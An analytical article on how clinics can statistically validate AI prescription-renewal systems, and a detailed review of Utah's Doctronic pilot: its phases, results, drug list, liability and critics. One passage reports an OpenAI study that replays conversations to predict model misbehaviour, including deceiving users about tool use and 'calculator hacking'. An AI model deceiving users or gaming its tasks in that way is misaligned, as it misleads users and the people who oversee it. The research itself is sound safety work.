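Disagreements also have to be sorted by severity. Physicians reviewing 1,000 renewals from one system might object to 90, each time because they wanted a more recent blood test. In 1,000 renewals from another system, they might object to only ten, two of which would have doubled a patient's dose of a blood thinner. The second system is much more dangerous, even though its agreement rate is 99% and the first system's is 91%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that the pilot's disagreements go through further review and risk scoring, which is the right approach.

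Separate error limits for each severity grade prevent a developer from offsetting a potentially fatal error by removing enough trivial ones, which a single weighted score would allow.

### Checking a sample after release

Once the system is released with less review, the clinic may check only a random 10% of its decisions. If five harmful decisions occur in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. To raise that chance to 95%, the clinic would have to check 45% of all decisions.

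Reviewers can also miss errors in the cases they sample. If they catch 30% of the harmful decisions they review, each harmful decision has a 3% chance of being both sampled and caught, and the chance of finding at least one of the five falls to 1 − 0.97^5, or 14%. The clinic's monthly report would usually show no harmful decisions even though five patients had received them.

Checking high-risk drugs more often makes better use of the same staff time. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a month, 500 of them about high-risk drugs, and the clinic has time to check 1,000. It could check a random 1,000, or all 500 high-risk decisions and a random 500 of the other 9,500.

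| | Random 10% | All high-risk drugs, plus 5.3% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five errors involve high-risk drugs: chance of sampling at least one | 41% | 100% |
| The same, but reviewers catch 30%: chance of finding at least one | 14% | 76% |
| All five errors involve other drugs: chance of sampling at least one | 41% | 24% |

A sample weighted toward the drugs a clinic considers dangerous works better than an unweighted one if the clinic has identified those drugs correctly and worse if it hasn't, so some checks should always go to the drugs that seem safe.

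The results then need reweighting to estimate the overall error rate, as in a panel test with extra difficult cases. If reviewers find four errors among the 500 high-risk decisions and one among the 500 others, and each of those others represents 19 decisions, the estimated total is 4 + 19, or 23 errors in 10,000 decisions (0.23%). If reviewers catch 30% of errors, dividing by 0.3 raises the estimate to about 0.77%.

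### Deciding when to stop

Sequential monitoring lets the clinic check results repeatedly, using stopping boundaries set in advance to account for the repeated checks. If the clinic instead waits for a fixed number of cases before looking, patients may continue to receive bad advice long after the evidence is clear. If it checks every day without such boundaries and stops at the first worrying figure, it will often stop a good system because of chance.

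*Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The clinic chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. After each case, it divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. It stops the system if this ratio is high enough, accepts the system if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise continues to the next case.

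Suppose a clinic considers a harmful-error rate of 0.1% acceptable and 0.5% unacceptable. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each harmful error multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. Yao and colleagues suggest a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real problem. By Wald's approximation, the clinic should then stop the system when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and accept it when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The clinic would therefore stop the system if two harmful errors occurred before about 110 clean cases had accumulated, and accept it after about 390 clean cases with no harmful errors.

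This approach takes far fewer cases than the 3,000 in the rule of three because it only has to show whether the error rate is nearer 0.1% or 0.5%. The figure of 390 clean cases allows a 20% chance of missing a real problem, which is high for medication advice. Reducing that chance to 5% raises the figure to about 730. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, even the 20% chance requires about 1,300 clean cases.

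After release, the clinic needs a version of the test that runs indefinitely. If the ratio kept accumulating, a long good period would hide a later problem. On a log scale, each error adds 1.6 and each clean case subtracts 0.004, so after 10,000 clean cases it would take 25 errors to get back to the starting point. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart prevents this by stopping the score from falling below zero. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that this lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results.

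The clinic also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. With a limit of 3, two errors within about 50 cases or three within about 450 would trigger it. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how a lower limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. For medication advice, a false alarm usually means a few days of full sign-off, so a fairly low limit makes sense.

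### Starting again after an update

The count of reviewed cases restarts whenever the model or prompt is updated, even if clinicians found no errors in the previous 9,000 cases. Zhao cites a study in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The clinic can save some work by replaying old requests with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Across 60 comparisons involving GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of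 the rates after release.

In its largest error for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. A hospital would risk a similar error if it replayed requests without a working connection to the drug database.

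Replaying past requests through an updated model is a good way to find problems before the update is released, but it is not a good reason to skip new reviews. A hospital could replay its last 10,000 requests and have pharmacists read the answers in which the drug, dose or decision changed. This would reveal many new mistakes with modest effort, but it would miss mistakes that both versions make and those that arise only in new conversations.

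### The harm from waiting

Collecting 10,000 reviews at 250 a month takes 40 months, and patients may go without medicines while they wait for a clinician. Doctronic, the company behind the system in Utah's pilot, makes this argument in its proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and cites estimates that the US spends $100 billion to $300 billion a year on direct healthcare because patients don't take their medicines. Much of that spending isn't due to slow renewals, since patients also stop because of cost or side effects. But someone who runs out of apixaban for a week does face a higher risk of stroke, and people who demand near-perfect evidence ignore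 that risk.

Ordinary care also has errors. Suppose that in 10,000 ordinary renewals, clinicians make 30 harmful errors and another 25 patients run out of a medicine for long enough to risk injury. A system that responds immediately does better if its harmful-error rate is below the combined 0.55%. If reviewers catch 30% of harmful errors, showing this takes 3/(0.0055 × 0.3), or about 1,800 clean reviews, instead of 10,000.

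However, a clinic that already uses the system with sign-off should compare less review with sign-off, not with the old queue. Suppose sign-off prevents harmful errors for a share ps of patients and causes harmful delays for a share d. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, removing sign-off helps patients when ps is less than d. If n reviews in a row find no harmful errors, the upper bound on ps is 3/n, whatever share of errors reviewers catch. The clinic therefore needs more than 3/d such reviews. If sign-off causes harmful delays for 5 patients in 10,000, the clinic needs more than 6,000.

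The catch rate drops out because reviewers who miss most errors provide little evidence of safety but also little protection. But if 4% of answers are harmful, a clinic whose reviewers rarely catch them should stop using the system altogether, even though removing review would make little difference. The release rule therefore needs an absolute limit on p as well as the comparison.

For a fair comparison, the same panel should judge the system's decisions and ordinary ones without knowing which is which, because clinicians' errors are just as easy to miss. The clinic also shouldn't compare a pessimistic upper bound for the system with an average for ordinary care. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty.

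Drug-safety researchers face a similar problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller, enough to put an upper limit of 2.4 per 1,000 on the rate of liver problems if none occurred. But the researchers expected some liver problems even if the drug caused none, so they added comparison groups. For renewals, if both the system and ordinary care had a harmful-error rate of 0.5%, showing that the system was no more than 0.25 percentage points worse would take about 10,000 cases in each group, even if reviewers judged every case correctly.

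In the meantime, a clinic can often shorten the delay without giving up the review. Many US states allow pharmacists to dispense a few days' supply in an emergency, which gives a clinician time to look at the renewal.

### A rule that a hospital could write down

Zhao proposes writing a reliability claim as a single testable statement that names the users, the version, the severity of failure and the upper bound it must meet. A hospital could adapt this for renewals. The example below uses illustrative numbers for moving one group of drugs from sign-off to review within a day.

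| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, prompt and drug database, for adults renewing any of 12 listed blood-pressure drugs at the same dose |
| Maximum rates (95% upper bounds, corrected for missed errors) | 0.1% for errors that could cause death or lasting injury; 1% for errors that could cause temporary harm |
| Sample | 5,000 consecutive cases from this group of drugs |
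| Catch rate | At least 200 planted errors, plus an independent second review of a random 10% of cases |
| Ordinary care | The same panel scores ordinary renewals blind, and staff count harmful delays; total harm must not be higher after the change |
| Return to sign-off | Any confirmed error that could cause death or lasting injury, a CUSUM alarm, or a catch rate below 50% |
| Update | Replay old requests, then collect a new sample under sign-off |

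The number of reviews needed depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 133 of the 200 planted errors, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 60%. If they then find no errors of the most serious kind in 5,000 reviews, the upper bound on the rate of those errors is 3/(5,000 × 0.6), or 0.1%. For errors that cause temporary harm, the system can meet the 1% limit if reviewers find up to 20.

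The second reviewer's findings show whether planted errors resemble real ones. If this reviewer finds 20 real harmful errors and the first reviewer caught 8 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 40%. This estimate leaves out errors that both reviewers miss. It is also very imprecise for a good system, because rereading 500 cases will turn up hardly any errors if the true rate is 0.1%. The rule therefore relies mainly on planted errors.

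A rule that allows none of the most serious errors in 5,000 cases will also reject some systems that meet the limit. If the true rate of these errors is 0.05%, half the maximum, reviewers who catch 60% of them would find 1.5 on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. If the true rate is 0.01%, that chance is 74%. The hospital could allow one or two errors and enlarge the sample to match, but it has to decide this before the count begins. At 100 renewals a day, 5,000 cases take 50 working days, which is a reasonable wait before hundreds of patients have their blood-pressure tablets renewed without a clinician reading the decision first.

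## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. The agreement includes a plan to withdraw physician sign-off. In the first phase, physicians approve every renewal. In the second, they review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and in the third, they check only a sample.

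The service opened in December 2025. In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* relays a Politico report that the service was the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals, but that describes the plan's eventual goal, which Doctronic has not yet reached.

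The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy oversees the pilot. Together with the regulator for a profession, the Office can agree not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time, though it can't change the law. Under the pilot, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise a renewal.

### How a renewal works

A patient begins a request by confirming that they are in Utah, naming the medicine, uploading an identity document and a selfie, and paying $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic describes the remaining steps. The patient photographs the pharmacy label or the bottle, and software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records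 of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over the case.

Otherwise the AI asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it is working, what side effects they have had, what else they take and whether their health has changed. It also asks about allergies and any blood tests that were due. Then it either recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

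The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or otherwise alter a treatment plan, and it may not renew controlled substances such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

### What the first 250 counts

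Part 3C of Schedule B, the section of the agreement on case review, sets out three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
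| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Published accounts disagree about whether the 250 refers to patients, as Healthesystems reports, or to prescriptions in each class of medicine, as Becker's Hospital Review reports. The signed agreement specifies patients, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must also approve each move.

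The Office describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, which differs slightly from the agreement. The difference matters because many patients take several medicines. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second renewal and sometimes a third. If patients averaged two each, 250 prescriptions would come from 125 people.

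Counting by group is a clear improvement, because under the old rule 250 uneventful renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have ended sign-off for blood thinners too. How much it helps depends on how mixed the groups are. The agreement's drug list assigns each medicine to a class, and if the state uses those classes, some groups will be very mixed. "Inflammation/Pain" has about 50 entries, including asthma inhalers, muscle relaxants, ibuprofen and prednisone, so 250 renewals would average about five per entry. Even if 250 reviews of a single drug found no harmful errors, the upper bound on its rate of harmful errors would still be at least 1.2%.

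Part 3C sets no pass marks for any of its measures. Doctronic must compare the AI's decisions with physicians' decisions, but it does not have to reach a particular level of agreement. In its answers to the public, the Office says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before review is reduced, and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. Doctronic's signed agreement leaves that number to the Office's judgement.

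None of the measures is a rate of harmful errors, although Doctronic must separately report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns about. The share of requests the AI approves is an odd measure, since a higher share could mean better judgement or less caution. The agreement also includes no test of the physicians, such as planting errors to see whether they catch them.

The system is allowed to change while the 250 renewals in a group are being counted. Schedule B describes a "multi-agent AI system" without naming a model or version, and it provides for regular updates and the use of patients' outcomes in training. Part 3C does not restart the count after an update, so the 250 renewals could come from several versions of the system.

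Moving from phase 1 to phase 2 removes the most protection. In phase 2 a physician still reads every decision, but the patient may have taken the first tablets by then. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promises review "soon after" the prescription goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline. Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the full review in the agreement.

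### Five months of results

The Office published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, those percentages give:

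| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

The 65 cases are the most important for safety, because in phase 2 those patients would have received their medicine before a physician asked for the missing information. The renewals were not necessarily harmful, since many of the test results might have been normal.

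TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare give percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the percentages depends on that number. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 84% to 95%, while with 1,000 it would run from 89% to 93%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs high agreement to move to the next phase, though the physicians may have judged every case honestly. They were also susceptible to automation bias. Because they relied on information that the AI had gathered, a gap in it could lead the physician and the AI to the same error, which would count as agreement.

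Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher agreement rate, which includes a second physician's review of the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals, so the second physicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. This suggests that some of the first physicians' requests were unnecessary. But this method can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved.

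The "at least one" rule is also very lenient. Suppose two physicians each want more information in 9% of cases, independently of each other. At least one would be satisfied in 99% of cases, but both in only 83%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Readers need that comparison to interpret a 91% agreement rate, but the slides give no figures for it. The May results don't show how often clinicians agree with each other overall, because they include second opinions only for disputed cases.

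In a status report about three months into the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the AI above "minor-to-moderate" risk, but those ratings cover only problems that a physician noticed. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

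The Office and the company seem to differ on what to do about overcaution. The Office wrote that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome" and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines. If tuning turned all 87 overcautious escalations into renewals, the AI would recommend about 807 of every 1,000 requests instead of 720. But the company can't change only those 87. It would have to loosen a general rule, which might also turn some of the 193 justified escalations into renewals. Physicians' earlier reviews would provide little evidence about the renewals that the looser rule added.

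### What a dispensing record leaves out

Much of the dispute about the pilot concerns what the AI and its reviewers can see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, compares a full electronic health record with the Surescripts record that Doctronic uses. A dispensing record lists the medicines a patient has collected. A full record can also contain:

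- laboratory results, such as the kidney tests that matter for metformin and some blood-pressure drugs
- blood pressure and heart rate over time, which can show that a dose has become too strong
- new diagnoses and pregnancies that the patient may not mention
- allergies and bad reactions, including reactions to a single dose
- hospital and specialist notes, which may show that a doctor stopped a drug even though the prescription is still active

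A woman taking sertraline, an antidepressant on Doctronic's list, might recently have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder at another clinic. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with that condition, but her dispensing record shows regular refills, which look like a reason to renew. The AI asks about changes in her health, but she may not mention the diagnosis because she thinks it is unrelated or would rather not discuss it with a chatbot. A physician reading the same transcript would then be no more likely to find out about it.

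The memorandum's main counterargument is that ordinary care often has the same gaps. Covering physicians approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

The memorandum also explains why these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The AI has neither advantage, and the missing information matters most for long-term conditions. Emergency refills are also exceptions, whereas Doctronic would routinely make decisions based on limited information.

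The Office considered three options and chose Option B. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Option B would have Doctronic recommend both steps and record why patients declined, but renew anyway. Option C would change nothing.

It had two main reasons for rejecting option A, neither very convincing. One was access, since many patients might have no record to retrieve. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under option A those patients could take the free appointment, and only people who declined it would lose access to the AI's renewals.

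The other reason was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which recent test results matter most, and that physicians review every renewal in phase 1. But the list includes metformin, statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, all of which depend on types of test that the memorandum gives as reasons to want a full record. Phase 1 review is also temporary, and a missing record will matter more in phases 2 and 3, when no physician reads the decision first. The strongest argument for option B is that patients' reasons for declining would show what stops records from reaching Doctronic, but the company could have collected those reasons under option A too.

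### Drugs that clinicians questioned after launch

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about particular medicines on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed new safeguards in the same memorandum.

| Medicine | Concern | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | It can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially after a heart attack | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
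| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Before every renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. First supply limited to 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year, with current test results on file |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | High blood sugar, bone loss, and a body that stops making its own steroid hormones | No AI renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
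| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Disturbed levels of salts such as potassium | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

The clot-prevention rules would catch a combination that the system may well encounter, since Doctronic's list includes both apixaban and ibuprofen. They would also reduce the AI's role mostly to renewing prescriptions between visits, because a patient on apixaban would need regular visits and recent blood tests. This smaller role seems about right for a drug where both a wrong renewal and a missed week can cause serious harm.

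The state has confirmed that it removed flecainide from the list. It also removed butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence and is used in some headache tablets. Butalbital was a strange choice for a programme whose stated focus is medicines with low potential for abuse. For the other medicines, the state mentions only a "clarification of process on certain drugs" in its slides.

According to the memorandum, several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before launch and recommended removing some medicines, which Doctronic did. Flecainide stayed on the list, but a few months later the Office accepted that it should be removed. The small group of reviewers probably missed or tolerated a risk that others thought obvious, much as pharmacists scoring the same text often flag different problems. Showing the list to both licensing boards first would have taken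 very little effort.

The state credits board members' public comments, not the physicians who were approving renewals. This isn't surprising, because a physician doing sign-off decides only whether one patient should get one more supply. Flecainide may be appropriate for that patient and still be a bad drug to renew without a physician. Few of the early patients would have taken it, so sign-off might also have continued for a long time without exposing the problem.

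The changes also came before any medicine had left phase 1, so a physician was still checking each renewal when the concerns emerged. Outsiders could examine the full list because the state had published it.

### Liability for a wrong renewal

The Office found a conflict between the agreement and Doctronic's terms of service. The agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic had malpractice insurance holding its AI to a physician's standard. Yet in its terms, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

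The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause, dropping the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's slides later listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements. The Office now says that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance covering AI-related risks or insure themselves.

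Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that physician may have approved it "through the protocol" set for the AI instead of reading the case. In phase 3, most renewals would name a physician who may never have seen the case. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

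Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the arrangement in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget's summary, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when prescribing errors injure patients. The new terms partly address this because patients no longer face a blanket waiver. An injured patient would still have to establish who was at fault, and the company, the physician who set the protocol and the pharmacist could each blame the others.

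### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

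The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. It concluded that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also said the board should have discussed its recommendation in a public meeting.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a much weaker one to the board's main objection, which concerns what happens once physicians stop approving renewals first. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians, a professional body for internists, similarly argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

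The board probably overstated how thorough ordinary renewals are. If a covering physician is clicking through a queue, as the Office's memorandum describes, the AI's questions about side effects and other medicines may be the fullest review the patient gets that year. Oskowitz went much further, telling Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's proposal cites its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. That study covered new complaints rather than renewals, and agreement with clinicians is not evidence that the AI is safer than they are.

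Doctronic's best argument is about patients who go without their medicines. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Taken at face value, that would be about 37,500 deaths a year. But his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal doesn't fix.

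The argument is still serious, but it supports having the service more than removing the physician. In phase 1, patients can already request a renewal at midnight, in several languages, without an appointment. Their gain from phase 2 would depend on how long they now wait for a physician's approval, but the agreement doesn't make time to renewal a benchmark until phase 3, too late to inform the decision about removing the physician.

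At the time of its status report, the Office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It had heard of possible advantages, including more thorough history-taking and convenience for pharmacists.

Relations between the board and the Office have improved since April. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board heard from the Office and outside experts on 18 June. A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover autonomous use. One board member, James Sutton, said that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals. Mello is now on the state's healthcare AI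 advisory group.

### The newer pilots

The Office has also started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's pilot. The evaluation includes validating the data the company reports, which is worth doing, but confirming that physicians agreed with 91% of recommendations would not show whether they were right to agree. To find out, evaluators would need to take a random sample of approved renewals, obtain the patients' full records and phone some of the patients. They could then count the errors that both the AI and the physician missed.

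The pilot's initial term ran to October 2026. The Office can extend it up to twice, by up to 12 months each time, and says it must decide on any continuation.

Utah has approved other companies. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot with Legion Health, a mental-health company whose AI may renew existing prescriptions, except those for benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Physicians review the first 250 requests, the same number as in Doctronic's original agreement.

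On 5 October the state announced three more pilots. One, with Expect Fitness, covers physical therapy and involves no medicines. In another, August AI will renew existing prescriptions for adults in a stable condition. Physicians will initially review each renewal in advance and later move to retrospective review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that this pilot draws on lessons from Doctronic's. The changes include third-party evaluators, better connections to health records, stronger accountability for the company and a formula for judging which medicines are too risky. The Office had to add outside evaluation to Doctronic's pilot partway through, and the other three changes address problems that critics raised about Doctronic after its launch.

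In the other new pilot, Nolla Health's app photographs a patient's face from five angles, grades the acne and can issue a first prescription, not just a renewal, for a treatment applied to the skin. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians review every prescription in the first phase and that physicians still check at least 10% of cases in the last. To advance, the AI must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug and has to go to a physician.

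Doctronic's agreement lacks these numbers. Doctronic scored 91% by its first reviewers' judgments, which would fail a 95% threshold, but 97% by the "either physician" count, which would pass. A pass mark therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, and the company shouldn't be free to choose that rule after seeing the results. The hard-stop rule is probably more useful than the pass mark because it targets dangerous errors directly. But the system could easily miss no unsuitable patients if few of them apply, so the state should also require a minimum number of such cases.

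It seems strange that the tougher test applies to acne creams while blood thinners have no published passing threshold. Nolla's AI starts new treatment, which calls for more caution, but the wrong cream is unlikely to be fatal. The Office could set similar thresholds for Doctronic when it decides on an extension or a move to phase 2.

Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which an accepted system gains new functions with less scrutiny than the original received. Utah's pilots expanded from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once Doctronic's system has proved safe. Scrutiny has also increased, at least on paper, since new proposals now go to outside clinicians, the board's working group and third-party evaluators. But according to the state's slides, there are about 40 further proposals, and each will need the careful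 reading that would have caught flecainide.

The state has also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two large health systems that will test AI tools and report their findings. They could run a better experiment than Doctronic can, because they hold patients' full records. If a health system let the AI decide renewals from the dispensing record alone and had pharmacists check the same decisions against the full record, it could measure how many harmful renewals the missing information causes. It could do this in silent mode, before the AI renewed any patient's prescription.
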